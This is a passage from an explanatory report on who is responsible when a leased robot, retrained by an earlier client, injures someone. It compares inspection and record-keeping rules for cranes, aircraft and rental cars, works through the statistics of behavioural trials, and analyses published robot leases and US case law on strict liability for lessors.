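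The aerial-lift standards close this gap by requiring a qualified mechanic to check the lift for modifications as well as malfunctions before every sale, lease or rental delivery. A 1999 edition, reprinted in a lift manual on ManualsOnline, requires the owner to have the lift inspected, serviced and adjusted to the manufacturer's requirements before each delivery. Under a similar rule, the robot would have been inspected between the warehouse's lease and the hospital's. The mechanic would have had to treat the crate training as a departure from the robot's original condition, and the owner would have had to deal with it before delivery.

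### Who may approve a change

American crane law distinguishes between competent and qualified people. The N.C. Department of Labor's *Subpart CC* defines a competent person as someone who can identify hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. A qualified person has a recognised degree, certificate or professional standing, or extensive experience, and has demonstrated the ability to solve problems in the field. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, adds in *Cranes & Derricks in Construction* that employers, not employees, are responsible for meeting the standard.

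A good robot mechanic would be qualified to inspect joints and brakes. It is much less clear who would be qualified to inspect the trained model's weights, since that requires knowing how to test its behaviour.

Inspection after a modification is also too late to decide whether the modification was a good idea. Crane owners need approval beforehand, under a rule that FindLaw reproduces:

1. The employer sends the manufacturer a detailed description of the change. If the manufacturer approves it in writing, the employer may go ahead, provided that the manuals and load charts are updated and the crane keeps its original safety factor, the margin between its strength and its rated load.
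2. If the manufacturer refuses to consider the technical merits, doesn't respond within 30 days or doesn't finish its review within 120 days, a registered professional engineer who is qualified on that equipment may approve the change instead. The engineer must specify which configurations the approval covers.
3. If the manufacturer reviews the change and rejects it with written reasons, the employer may not make it. A rejection without written reasons counts as a refusal to review, so the employer can go to an engineer.

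A 1993 OSHA bulletin describes an accident with a crane to which someone had added a torque arm, a jib and a power pack. The torque arm fell and killed an engineering inspector. OSHA found that nobody had told the crane's manufacturer about the changes or obtained its written approval.

Under a similar rule for robots, the owner in the example would have sent the maker a description of the crate training. If the maker had not replied, an engineer might have approved the training for use in a warehouse closed to the public. That approval would not have covered the hospital, so the owner would have needed a new one.

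The timetable would have to change, though, because a review of up to 120 days is longer than many robot leases. Makers could instead approve a class of changes in advance, such as separate adapters that clients train with the maker's own tools under a fixed speed limit. The safety factor is harder to adapt. An engineer can calculate how much stronger a steel boom is than its load requires, but there is no accepted number for how safely a model controls a robot around people.

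### Records that stay with the machine

The crane inspection rules require written records only of monthly and yearly inspections, not of the inspection after a modification, which would matter most for a retrained robot. The retention periods are also short. The visitor's accident happened twelve months into the hospital's lease, so every inspection record from the warehouse's term would have been at least a year old, and the warehouse could lawfully have discarded them all.

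Aircraft records last much longer. Owners and operators must keep up-to-date records of the total hours on the airframe and engines, the state of each part with a limited life, and how they complied with each airworthiness directive, a mandatory safety order from the aviation regulator. They must also keep a form for every major alteration. These records stay with the aircraft, and a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the seller to give them to the buyer. Owners and operators can discard records of routine work after a year, or sooner if later work replaces it. Each routine record includes the signature and certificate number of the person who approved the aircraft's return to service.

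These regulations cover sales. For leases, the contract usually requires the airline to return the records with the aircraft, and either to leave an agreed amount of life in the engines and other parts or to pay for the shortfall. For a robot, the equivalent of the alteration form would be a permanent entry stating that the warehouse had trained the model on crate handling, starting from a specified version, and that the owner had kept the result. The hospital could have read that entry before accepting the robot.

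Under LOLER, the examiner sends the report to both the lessor and the employer using the equipment, which would keep the owner informed during a bare hire. If a defect creates an immediate risk of serious injury, the examiner must also send a copy to the enforcing authority.

Zeng needed a simpler measurement, one that both parties had signed at delivery and could repeat at return. A technician could have recorded how far the arm moved and how much motor current it used. Even then, the parties might have argued about how much stiffness was normal after a few days' work. Model weights are easier to check for changes. If the hash at return matches the hash at delivery, nobody has changed the file. If the hashes differ, the owner needs an update log to tell a client's training from an update that the maker sent over the network.

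### Recalls

A recall deals with a fault that affects a whole group of machines. Under the Raechel and Jacqueline Houck Safe Rental Car Act of 2015, a US rental company that receives a recall notice must stop renting out the affected cars as soon as practicable and within 24 hours, or within 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 vehicles in its fleet. The company may rent the cars again once they are repaired. If no repair is available yet, it may rent them after a temporary fix, provided that the notice describes one that eliminates the risk. The Act also lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigate and punish rental companies (NHTSA, 2016).

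According to Auto Rental News, the company's time to comply with the ban starts when it receives the written notice, which can be weeks or months after the recall becomes public. The ban covers only cars in the company's possession when the notice arrives, so the company does not have to call back a car that a customer is already driving. U.S. Code definitions also limit the ban to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that are rented without a driver, for an initial term of less than four months, from a fleet of at least 35.

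If lawmakers copied those limits for robots, they would exempt Liu Xiaocheng's fleet of just over 20 machines, every robot rented with an operator, and the hospital's twelve-month lease.

In a report on rental trucks, NHTSA found that all six companies it examined could identify recalled trucks electronically. A robot owner could similarly search its fleet for the hash of a recalled model, but the search would miss any robot whose fine-tuning had been merged into the recalled weights, because the merged file has a different hash. The owner therefore also has to record which version each robot's weights came from. If the fine-tuning is stored in a separate adapter, the owner can replace the recalled base model beneath it, but the new combination needs its own tests.

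No recall would have helped the hospital's visitor. The maker had released no faulty version, and the crate habit existed in one robot.

### What a handover test would include

Together, the older regimes suggest six checks for a robot that is moving between clients. In the warehouse and hospital example, they would have worked roughly as follows:

| Check | What the technician does | What it would have found | What it cannot show |
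|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists and hashes every model, adapter, scaling file, limit and saved instruction, including any on a server | The weights from the end of the warehouse's lease | Whether those weights are safe |
| Comparison with the baseline | Compares each hash with the recorded copy and explains every difference | Weights that differ from the maker's version | How the difference affects movement |
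| Erasure | Deletes maps, recordings and stored memory | The warehouse's floor plan and camera images | What the model learned from them |
| Recall check | Looks up each model version and the version it came from | Nothing | Faults from one client's training |
| Physical inspection | Measures joints, grippers, cameras, brakes and the emergency stop | Perhaps a loose joint after a year of crates | Faults in the software |
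| Behavioural trials | Runs the next client's tasks with people nearby | Crates moving at warehouse speed | Failures too rare to appear |

The owner in the example already knew the weights had changed, because it had chosen to keep them. The inventory and comparison would have recorded that choice, but only the trials would have shown that the robot still swung crates quickly enough to hurt someone.

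The technician should run the trials last, after any update or compression, on the exact files that the next client will use. The owner should decide what to preserve before erasing anything, since the recordings may be the only evidence of how an earlier client trained the robot.

The earlier client may have a say in that decision. For cars, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a crash recorder the property of the lessee while the car is leased. Others can retrieve it only with the lessee's consent, with a court's permission or under a few other exceptions. A similar rule for robots would protect the warehouse's privacy, but it could also prevent the owner from keeping recordings it might later need to defend itself. The owner could settle this by getting the warehouse's consent in the lease.

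### How much a clean trial run proves

Suppose a robot has a fixed chance p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the owner can say only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. The owner would need about 30,000 such trials to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

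It helps to translate these rates into a year of work. If the robot carries something past a person 50 times a day, it does so 18,250 times during the hospital's lease. At one minute per trial, the figures are:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Testing time | Failures the bound still allows in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 20 minutes | About 2,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours | About 180 |
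| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours | About 18 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 hours | About 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Most failures would injure nobody. But even 30,000 clean trials could not rule out a couple of failures in the hospital during one lease.

The testing in the last row is also expensive. Five hundred hours is three weeks of continuous testing, which would cost the owner about $2,100 in lost rent at $3,000 a month. If someone earning $30 an hour had to walk past the robot in each trial, wages would add $15,000. The total would be nearly half what the hospital pays in a year. Testing on this scale is impossible for an event robot that changes hands every day.

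A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the robot's failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. If the owner then retrains the robot to fix the fault, the owner should restart the trial count from zero.

A company with a large fleet can pool its test results. If 100 robots have identical files and hardware, 300 trials on each give 30,000 trials of the same software. Those results don't carry over to a robot that still has the warehouse's training, because no other robot has the same weights. This is a practical reason to reset each robot exactly to a standard version, even when the client's training seemed harmless.

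Small tests are much better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones. If the warehouse's training made the robot swing crates too fast half the time, five trials would have a 97% chance of revealing the habit. If it did so 5% of the time, 60 trials would be enough for a 95% chance. A habit learned from an earlier client's everyday work is likely to appear often in the right conditions, so a short test with a crate and a passer-by would probably have prevented the accident.

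Technicians can check some risks without thousands of trials. For a speed limit in the controller, the technician can check the recorded value and measure the robot's speed a few times. The evidence comes mainly from how the controller works, and the trials only confirm that the controller is set correctly.

### Why the depot is not the hospital

The calculation assumes independent trials under the conditions the robot will meet later. At an owner's depot, the same technician may walk past the same crate in the same light 300 times. If the technician tests ten different situations 30 times each, and the robot always behaves the same way within a situation, the owner effectively has ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26% of situations instead of 1% of trials.

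The robot's failure rate also depends on how often it meets the situations it handles badly. Suppose people come within reach of the robot on 2% of its trips at the depot and 40% at the hospital, and that it mishandles the crate on 1% of those trips and never on others. With the same weights, it would fail about once in 5,000 trips at the depot and once in 250 at the hospital. In 300 ordinary depot trials, people would come within reach about six times, and inspectors would have only a 6% chance of seeing the fault. If someone came within reach in every trial, the chance would be 95%.

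The owner should therefore ask the hospital what the robot will encounter there and use its trials to test for that. A depot will still lack some of these conditions, such as beds in corridors, people in wheelchairs and visitors who don't know how the robot moves. The floor can matter too. Legal Daily reports that in December 2025 a rented humanoid was performing at a restaurant opening in Hangzhou when a red carpet made it lose its balance. It fell and smashed a drinks machine. The lessor had told the organiser to provide level ground, but the contract did not cover such an accident, and the two sides shared the loss. Several lessors now check the floor, the layout and the movement of people before they accept a booking.

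Older rules often require part of the test to be repeated on site. LOLER requires a new examination after equipment is assembled at a new site if its safety depends on how it is installed. A procedure for aerial lifts at CSUDH, a California university, requires the operator to formally evaluate each new or unfamiliar location. The strictest example is for cranes that lift people, where the crew must make a trial lift before each shift with no one on the platform and a load of at least the expected weight (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). The crew must repeat the trial whenever the crane moves to a new location or returns to an old one. They must also repeat it when the lift route changes, unless a competent person finds that the new route adds no safety risk.

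A robot's site trial could follow the same pattern. Before the hospital opened a corridor to visitors, its staff could have sent the robot along the actual route with a padded crate and a low speed limit while colleagues pushed beds and wheelchairs past it. They could have raised the limit gradually and repeated the trial after any change to the route or the model.

For aerial lifts, the owner checks the machine and the operator checks the workplace. That division is harder to keep for a robot whose movements depend on what its cameras see. A hospital that leases the robot probably can't interpret a change in its model weights, and the owner doesn't know the hospital's corridors. They would need to run a trial on site together, and their lease would have to settle who pays for it and who can refuse the robot if it fails the trial.

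## What robot leases say about injuries, changes and returns

Published robot leases make the client responsible for most of the safety work at the site and most of the cost of injuries. Standard Bots, an American company that leases robot arms, requires the client to assess the risks of all the work planned for an arm before using it. The client must also choose the safety settings and decide whether the arm needs extra emergency stop buttons.

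Two of the most detailed contracts come from American makers that own the robots they lease. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) covers Spot, a four-legged industrial robot. Bear Robotics' *Customer Agreement Terms & Conditions* (2026) covers Servi, a wheeled robot that carries dishes in restaurants. RobotLAB's *Terms and Conditions* apply to two older humanoids, NAO and Pepper. Two more contracts come from Germany: United Robotics Group's *Lease and Service Conditions* (2024) and Quadruped Robotics' *Rental Agreement*, a draft for shorter rentals.

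These are standard terms. A client with a large order may be able to negotiate better ones, and the signed order can include further promises that outsiders don't see.

### Who promises to pay for an injury

Under the Spot lease, Boston Dynamics promises to cover injury claims that outsiders bring against the client, but only to the extent that the injuries are "caused exclusively by Defects". A defect is a substantial fault in material or workmanship that materially affects the robot's operation or performance as described in its user guide. The promise excludes any part of an injury that arises from the client's negligence or from use that doesn't follow the guide.

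The client's promise to the maker is much wider. It covers any injury from the client's use of the robot that the maker's promise does not cover, except to the extent that the maker was negligent or committed unlawful or wilful misconduct.

If hospital B had leased its humanoid on these terms, the owner's indemnity would probably not apply. The motors and assembly were sound, and it is doubtful whether the training left over from the warehouse counts as "workmanship". Even if it does, the owner could argue that the defect was not the exclusive cause of the accident, because the hospital contributed by setting no speed limit.

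The hospital's indemnity might not fully apply either. A court could well consider the owner negligent because it knew about the crate training, kept it and sent the robot to a hospital. Neither promise would cover the share of the loss caused by this negligence, and ordinary injury law would determine who bears it.

Bear Robotics indemnifies its clients only against claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property. The client must indemnify Bear against claims for death and bodily injury from the use of the robot, except to the extent that the robot failed to operate materially as the agreement and Bear's written rules require. How much this exception protects the client depends on how precisely the rules describe the robot's behaviour. If they set a maximum speed near people and the robot exceeded it, the client would not have to indemnify Bear for the resulting harm. Without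 such a limit, a robot that swings a crate into a visitor may be operating as described, and the client may have to cover the claim.

A maker can describe fairly completely how a dish-carrying robot should move. It is much harder to describe how a humanoid should move when clients train it for new tasks, so an exception of this kind would probably protect hospital B less than it protects a restaurant.

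United Robotics Group accepts more responsibility for injuries, probably because German law restricts how far standard terms can exclude liability for personal injury. It is liable without a cap if its own culpable breach of duty injures someone, and the client does not have to indemnify it for harm attributable to the company. However, it excludes its strict liability for defects that predate the contract. Training residue, if it is a defect at all, is usually one of these, so the hospital would have to show that the company was at fault.

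An indemnity covers only what the party giving it can pay, so the leases also require insurance. Boston Dynamics requires the client to carry liability insurance for injury and death throughout the term but sets no minimum amount. Bear Robotics asks for the coverage that similar businesses normally carry. Standard Bots can set the policy limits, and the client must name the company as an additional insured.

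### What a twelve-month cap does to a $200,000 loss

Boston Dynamics caps its total liability to the client, for any kind of claim, at what the client paid it in the twelve months before the event. Suppose the hospital pays the visitor $200,000 and has a valid claim against the owner for the whole amount. It has paid $36,000 in rent, so it recovers at most that amount and bears at least $164,000, or 82% of the loss.

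The cap is lowest at the start of a lease, when the client knows least about how the robot behaves. After three months, the hospital would have paid $9,000 and would bear $191,000. A company that hired a humanoid for one day at 3,500 yuan could recover about $517. Even at Agility's price of $8,500 a month, a year's payments total only $102,000, excluding the deployment fee.

Small differences in wording can change these figures considerably. Boston Dynamics counts everything the client has paid it over the twelve months, so a hospital with six robots at the same rent would have a cap of $216,000, more than the visitor's loss. Bear Robotics counts all payments under the agreement over the same period. RobotLAB counts only payments for the specific product or service behind the claim, but has no twelve-month limit. For a single robot after three years, the cap would be $36,000 under the Boston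 Dynamics or Bear Robotics contract and $108,000 under RobotLAB's.

The Spot cap has three exceptions, for breaches of the ban on reverse engineering, the rules on permitted use and the software licence. Nearly all the duties in those clauses fall on the client, so the exceptions would rarely help a hospital recover more than $36,000. They mainly expose a client that breaks the rules to claims for indirect losses, which the lease otherwise bars for both sides. Bear's cap has no listed exceptions. Neither company caps what a client may owe under the client's own indemnity.

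As a result, the hospital's loss may depend on which company the visitor sues. Suppose a court holds the owner 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. Suppose also that state law lets the visitor collect the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the loss by fault. If the owner pays the $200,000, it can recover the hospital's 40% under the indemnity, so the hospital bears $80,000. If the hospital pays, it can claim $120,000 from the owner. If a court applied the Spot cap to that claim, the hospital would recover only $36,000 and bear the other $164,000.

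### What clients and owners may change

| Owner | Changes the client may make | Condition at return, apart from normal wear |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | None without written approval; joint-level programming needs a special licence | "Good Condition", including working order |
| Bear Robotics | None without written consent | Substantially as at the start |
| Standard Bots | May train the robot, but not with outside software | Working order |
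| United Robotics Group | None without consent | As recorded at handover |
| RobotLAB | None to the robot; a client that alters the map takes the risk | Good working condition, in the original packaging |
| Quadruped Robotics | None that remain at return, without written consent | Fully repaired and working |

Boston Dynamics also requires that all repairs be done by the company or an affiliate it has approved. This gives the owner a chance to notice mechanical problems, but a client can retrain a robot without sending it in for repair.

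The special licence lets a client program Spot joint by joint. The client must acknowledge that this "may cause the robot to behave in unexpected ways" that are inconsistent with its documentation. The lease measures defects against that documentation, so the client would have difficulty blaming Boston Dynamics for such behaviour. The acknowledgement covers only the client that buys the licence, and the terms do not require Boston Dynamics to warn whoever leases the same robot next.

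Standard Bots' terms are the only ones in this group that plainly treat training as a normal part of the lease. The client owns the training data and the models it develops, but the company can access them remotely and may use them to improve its products, including by giving them to other customers as models or templates. The company promises to safeguard confidential business information, the client's identity and personal data. Another customer would not learn from those safeguards how fast a model moves. Under such terms, warehouse A's crate training could reach hospital B on a robot that had never been in the warehouse.

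Bear Robotics instead owns all the usage data and any improvements it makes from them. The data include images of the restaurant's patrons, and the restaurant is responsible for getting their consent.

Bear's clients may use a robot only at the authorised site named in the order, and Bear owes no warranty repairs for errors that result from moving it. Bear may swap a robot on the client's premises "for any reason, or for no reason at all". A swap changes little if all its robots run identical software, but a hospital that had tested a trained humanoid in its corridors would have to repeat the test on the replacement, which might have come from another client.

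Owners can also change the software during the lease. United Robotics Group may make any updates it considers necessary without the client's consent. Bear Robotics may modify its products without notice, unless it is withdrawing an important feature, and it disclaims liability for the changes. The client's indemnity continues after such an update but excludes harm from a robot that no longer operates as the agreement requires.

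RobotLAB is especially strict about maps. A client that refuses the company's remapping service and changes the robot's map itself must release RobotLAB from responsibility for injury or death. The client must also cover any claims that result from the change, even if it consulted RobotLAB first. Remapping is one of the most ordinary changes a client could want, because a robot needs a new map whenever the furniture or the building changes.

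### Chemical contamination and leftover training

Boston Dynamics prohibits clients from using Spot anywhere that would contaminate it in a way that washing with water and mild soap cannot fully remedy, or that would prevent servicing or make servicing a health risk. The client must promptly report any potential contamination in writing, and must pay the robot's replacement value if the robot is beyond recovery.

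Under the lease, warehouse A would have to tell the owner if it returned a Spot that might carry traces of a hazardous chemical, but it would have no specific duty to disclose software changes, such as retrained movements. The requirement to return the robot in working order would not help much, because a robot that passes crates quickly works very well by a warehouse's standards.

An exact reset could do for software what soap and water do in the Spot lease. The client would report all training, and the owner would do the reset. If a reset was impossible, or the owner wanted to keep the training, the owner would have to tell the next client what training remained.

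United Robotics Group's conditions come closest to this. The owner and the client inspect the robot together at handover and at return, and the client must return it in the condition they recorded at handover. The conditions don't limit that record to the robot's physical state. If the parties included a hash of every model file, the client would have to return the robot with the same files, apart from any updates the owner had made, or pay to restore them.

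Quadruped Robotics requires clients to return the robot without alterations, which could include software changes. However, it records the robot's condition before shipment only in photographs, which wouldn't show those changes. It charges €50 for cleaning and inspection, which would hardly pay for the five hours needed to run 300 behavioural trials.

The Spot, Bear and United Robotics Group contracts do not require the owner to reset a returned robot before leasing it again, tell a client how earlier clients trained it, or warrant that its weights are free of that training. Boston Dynamics warrants Spot's material and workmanship, and Bear Robotics warrants that its robot will materially meet the requirements in its agreement and rules. Standard Bots warrants that its software will substantially match its manuals. A robot could meet all of these warranties and still move at the speed it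 was trained to use in an earlier client's warehouse.

The next client has little time to discover such a habit. United Robotics Group presumes that the robot arrived without defects unless the client reports one within three days. Standard Bots allows five days, but its deadline applies only to faults that an inspection could reasonably have revealed. The next client may also not learn of earlier disputes, because Bear Robotics and its clients must keep any arbitration confidential.

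An earlier client might still have to pay after its lease ends, because the indemnities in the Spot lease remain in force. If warehouse A had leased on those terms, the owner could argue that the visitor's injury came from the warehouse's use of the robot. This argument is weak in the example because the owner decided to keep the training. It would be stronger if the warehouse had trained the robot without permission and hidden it. The hospital could not rely on the indemnity directly, because the warehouse gave it only to the owner.

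### Warranties in American lease law

State law also applies to American leases. Most of the relevant law comes from Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states have enacted with local changes. Massachusetts law governs the Spot lease. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2A-212*, a lessor that deals in the kind of goods leased implicitly promises that they are merchantable, which includes being fit for their ordinary purposes. Its *Section 2A-213* adds an implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose if the lessor has reason to know what the client needs the goods for and that the client is relying on the lessor's skill to supply suitable ones.

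The fitness warranty suits the example better. A robot's ordinary purpose is hard to identify when its maker offers it for almost any job. But the owner presumably knew that this robot would carry things past hospital visitors, and the hospital relied on the owner to supply a suitable one. The owner would probably breach the warranty by supplying a robot that still moved at warehouse speed.

Owners routinely exclude both warranties. The New York State Senate's *Section 2-A-214. Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* requires an exclusion of the merchantability warranty to be written and conspicuous and to use the word "merchantability". A general phrase such as "as is" can remove all implied warranties if it is written and conspicuous, according to *Requirements for making language in lease agreement conspicuous*, a guide from the equipment finance trade group ELFA. Boston Dynamics and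 Bear Robotics both print their disclaimers in capitals and name merchantability and fitness, so the disclaimers would probably meet such rules.

Express promises are harder to exclude. Under the same New York section, a disclaimer has no effect to the extent that it cannot reasonably be read together with an express warranty. If the owner had promised in the signed order that the robot would arrive with a named model version and no training from earlier clients, a general disclaimer would probably not cancel that promise. The cap could still limit what the hospital recovered for a breach.

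A salesperson's spoken assurance would help a client much less, because both American makers treat the written contract as the complete agreement. Boston Dynamics also rules out using trade customs to interpret the lease, so even if resetting returned robots became standard in the industry, a client could not use that custom to argue that the lease requires it.

### Paying for a robot that nobody can use

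Neither implied warranty applies in a finance lease, because the lessor only provides the money. The client has to bring warranty claims against the supplier instead. Section 2A-209 of Massachusetts law, as listed by Justia, makes the client a beneficiary of the supplier's contract with the lessor.

A business client with a finance lease must also keep paying rent after it accepts the robot. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2A-407* makes the client's promises under the lease irrevocable at that point, which lawyers call a "hell or high water" obligation. If the hospital had signed a three-year finance lease and stopped using the robot after the accident, it would still owe the remaining 24 monthly payments of $3,000, or $72,000. It could seek repairs or damages from the supplier but could not withhold rent from the lessor in the meantime.

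Owners can impose a similar duty by contract when the law does not. Standard Bots makes the client's payments "absolute and unconditional". Boston Dynamics requires the client to keep paying rent despite defects, but if the company cannot repair or replace a defective robot within 30 days, either side may end the lease, and the client gets back any unused advance payment. This would help a hospital whose robot was moving as a previous client had trained it to only if that counted as a defect.

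A RobotLAB client may have two contracts, a subscription with RobotLAB and a financing agreement with Ascentium Capital. If RobotLAB fails to fix a robot, the client might therefore still have to pay Ascentium.

### Why the lease does not bind the visitor

Because the visitor signed none of these contracts, the caps and indemnities divide the cost between the businesses without reducing what the visitor can claim for negligence. Boston Dynamics and Bear Robotics word their exclusions of indirect losses to include claims by third parties, but two companies cannot normally sign away the rights of someone outside their agreement. If the hospital went bankrupt, the owner would still owe the visitor whatever a court had ordered it to pay, and might recover nothing under the hospital's indemnity.

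Claims for breach of warranty are more complicated, because a warranty begins as a promise to the client and states disagree about which outsiders can use it. Under a generous rule in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2A-216*, an injured person who did not lease the goods can still sue the manufacturer, supplier or lessor for breach of warranty or negligence if the defendant could have expected that the goods might affect that person. The defendant cannot contract out of this rule.

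Massachusetts also makes disclaimers of the implied warranties unenforceable for personal injuries, under *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 106 § 2A-214A*. That section still lets a lessor and a business client agree on how to divide the cost of such injuries. The visitor could therefore ignore the disclaimer in a Spot-type lease, but the hospital and the owner would still have to divide the cost under their indemnities.

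The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2A-214A* makes exclusions of the implied warranties unenforceable in consumer leases. That could matter for household humanoids such as NEO, which 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) offer on a monthly subscription. The pre-order terms cap the company's liability at the customer's deposit, but 1X presents the full terms only at purchase.

New York and New Hampshire both limit what an injured outsider can claim under a lease warranty. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-A-216* (2014), a disclaimer that binds the client also binds an injured outsider who relies on the warranty. The New Hampshire General Court's *Section 382-A:2A-216* extends the warranty only to the client's family, household and guests at home, although other legal principles may extend it further. In either state, a visitor injured by a hospital's leased robot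 would probably do better to sue for negligence or under product liability law. In the EU, businesses cannot exclude product liability by contract.

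## When the owner of a leased machine must compensate the injured

Product liability law may help the hospital's visitor more than a warranty would, because the claim does not depend on what the lease says. Under strict liability, a business that supplies a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the business was careful. The best-known version of this rule is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that judges often follow. The section covers businesses that sell the type of product that caused the harm, but not one-off sellers, and it does not mention leases. Since 1965, courts in many states have nevertheless applied it to companies whose business is leasing. Those cases involved trucks, cars and industrial machines, so applying them to a robot that an earlier client has retrained takes some inference.

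### How lessors came under strict liability

The first such decision was the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Cintrone v. Hertz Truck Leasing, Etc* (1965). A delivery company had leased nine trucks from Hertz, which maintained them. A Hertz mechanic inspected the trucks every 14 days. Drivers took them to Hertz's garage each evening for fuel and could report faults there. In April 1961 the brakes failed on one truck, which was 11 feet high, and it hit a bridge with a clearance of nine and a half feet. Francisco Cintrone, the driver's helper, sued Hertz for his injuries.

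The jury did not find Hertz negligent. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but ordered a new trial, because the trial judge should also have let the jury decide whether Hertz had supplied a truck that was unfit for use. If it had, Hertz would be liable even if it had been careful. The majority reasoned that a rental company puts vehicles into circulation much as a manufacturer or retailer does, and that its vehicles get heavier use than most privately owned ones. Customers rely on the company because they have little opportunity to judge a vehicle's condition. The majority also cited a 1958 federal case about a wire strap that snapped during ship repairs, where the judges observed that only the supplier "knows the actual history of prior use of the equipment". This gap in knowledge is even wider with a retrained robot, since a hospital might notice a frayed strap but could not see a change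 in model weights.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Francioni v. Gibsonia Truck Corp* (1977) followed the same path. Valentino Francioni crashed when the steering of his employer's leased truck failed. The jury cleared the lessor of negligence, but the court revived the strict liability claim. It gave four reasons that other courts had also relied on:

- the lessor may be the only supplier that the injured person can sue;
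- strict liability gives the lessor a reason to supply safer equipment;
- the lessor can keep defective products out of circulation more easily than the user can;
- the lessor can spread the cost of injuries by adjusting the rent.

The last reason is stronger for owners with many robots. An owner with 100 robots and one $200,000 accident a year could cover the cost by raising the monthly rent on each robot by about $167, or 5.6% of a $3,000 rent. For an owner with 20 robots, the same accident would cost $10,000 per robot, more than three months' rent, so they would need insurance.

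Florida extended the rule to second-hand equipment. In *American Aerial Lift, Inc. v. Perez* (1993), a painter who had fallen from a leased scissor lift argued that its entrance should have had a fixed gate instead of two chains. The lessor had bought the lift used, without a gate, and had not altered it. The Florida District Court of Appeal held that a commercial lessor is strictly liable for a design defect that exists when the lease begins, although a seller of used goods usually is not. The Supreme Court of Florida confirmed strict liability for commercial lessors in *Samuel Friedland Family Enterprises v. Amoroso* (1994), a case about a rented sailboat that broke.

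The Perez judges also ordered a new trial so that a jury could divide responsibility among the lessor, the manufacturer, the distributor and the lift's previous owner. A jury in a robot case might similarly assign part of the blame to warehouse A. If the visitor had not sued the warehouse, that share of the damages might go unpaid.

Cintrone, Francioni and Perez all worked for the client. Workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their own employer, so the lessor was an obvious defendant. The hospital's visitor can sue both the hospital and the owner.

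### Where states differ

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has since replaced section 402A with a separate Restatement (Third) on product liability. Section 20 of the new version expressly includes lessors, and it also covers businesses that provide a product to promote its use. In *Beattie v. Beattie*, a 2001 decision, a Delaware court relied on the promotion provision to hold that a car dealer could be strictly liable for a demonstration car it had supplied to a salesman. A maker that lends a hospital a robot for a free trial could plausibly be liable on the same basis. The court also said that strict liability protects bystanders, which matters to a visitor who was not using the robot.

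A Restatement becomes law in a state only if that state's courts adopt it. California's Supreme Court had already extended strict liability to lessors in a unanimous 1970 decision, Price v. Shell Oil. In Delaware, a person injured by a defective product can rely on strict liability if the supplier leased it out but not if the supplier sold it, because Delaware's judges treat the state's commercial code as the only source of no-fault claims after a sale.

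In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state's highest court, which had not yet decided the question, would follow the majority. A volunteer at a racetrack had fallen off the back of a leased golf car. The racetrack sought contribution from the lessor, which allegedly knew that people rode on the back but had added no warning. The judge let the claim continue. Hospital B could make a similar claim against the robot's owner, subject to the indemnities in their lease.

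The rule covers only companies in the business of leasing. In 1977 New Hampshire's highest court refused to apply it to a land trust that had leased a crane to a construction company owned by the trust's founder. A warehouse that rented a spare robot to a neighbour just once would probably escape strict liability for the same reason, but it could still be liable for negligence.

### Companies that only provide the money

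Courts have generally exempted finance lessors. In the California Court of Appeal's *Arriaga v. CitiCapital Commercial Corp* (2008), a finance company bought a glue-spreading machine that a company called AVP had chosen, then leased it to AVP. The supplier shipped the machine directly to AVP, which could buy it for $101 at the end of the lease. AVP cut one corner off a safety guard and later sold the machine to another business. A worker there, Guillermo Arriaga, caught his finger where the guard was missing.

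Arriaga's case is close to a training residue case, since one user changed the machine and the next user's worker was injured. Arriaga sued the manufacturer, the retailer, AVP and the finance company's successor, CitiCapital. The California Court of Appeal rejected the strict liability claim against CitiCapital because a finance lessor profits from supplying money, does not choose the equipment, and has no continuing relationship with the manufacturer through which it could press for safer products. The court also held that CitiCapital had no duty to inspect the machine.

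In *Nath v. National Equipment Leasing Corp* (1980), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania considered each of the four Francioni reasons. A worker who lost three fingers to a wire-stripping machine had already won a $175,000 verdict against the manufacturer, so the lessor was not his only source of compensation. The lessor had never seen the machine and lacked the skill to find a defect. It could perhaps have spread the cost through higher rents, but the judges did not think that was enough on its own to make it liable. They also gave less weight to the contract's wording, which labeled the deal a lease and provided for the machine's return, than to the fact that the client had selected and ordered the machine before asking for finance.

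These reasons fit a bank that pays for a humanoid and never handles it. They fit much less well if the client stops paying and the bank repossesses the robot and leases it to someone else. The bank would then be choosing a robot for a new client and could inspect it. The owner in the warehouse and hospital example could not use the exception, because it took the robot back and leased it again, which counts as ordinary commercial leasing under Arriaga.

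New York Appellate Digest's *Leasing Company Which Never Had Possession of the Product* summarises a 2015 New York case about a garbage truck. Strict liability did not apply to a finance lessor linked to the truck's purchaser, but it can apply to a manufacturer's own finance company. A robot maker that leases through a finance subsidiary therefore cannot count on escaping strict liability. The garbage truck lessor also failed to get a negligence claim dismissed. Its lease had made the client its agent for inspecting the truck on delivery, so the lessor might be liable if the client inspected it carelessly.

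The exception is not settled everywhere. ELFA notes that no Wisconsin case has decided whether a finance lessor can be strictly liable, though it considers such liability unlikely.

### When the defect has to exist

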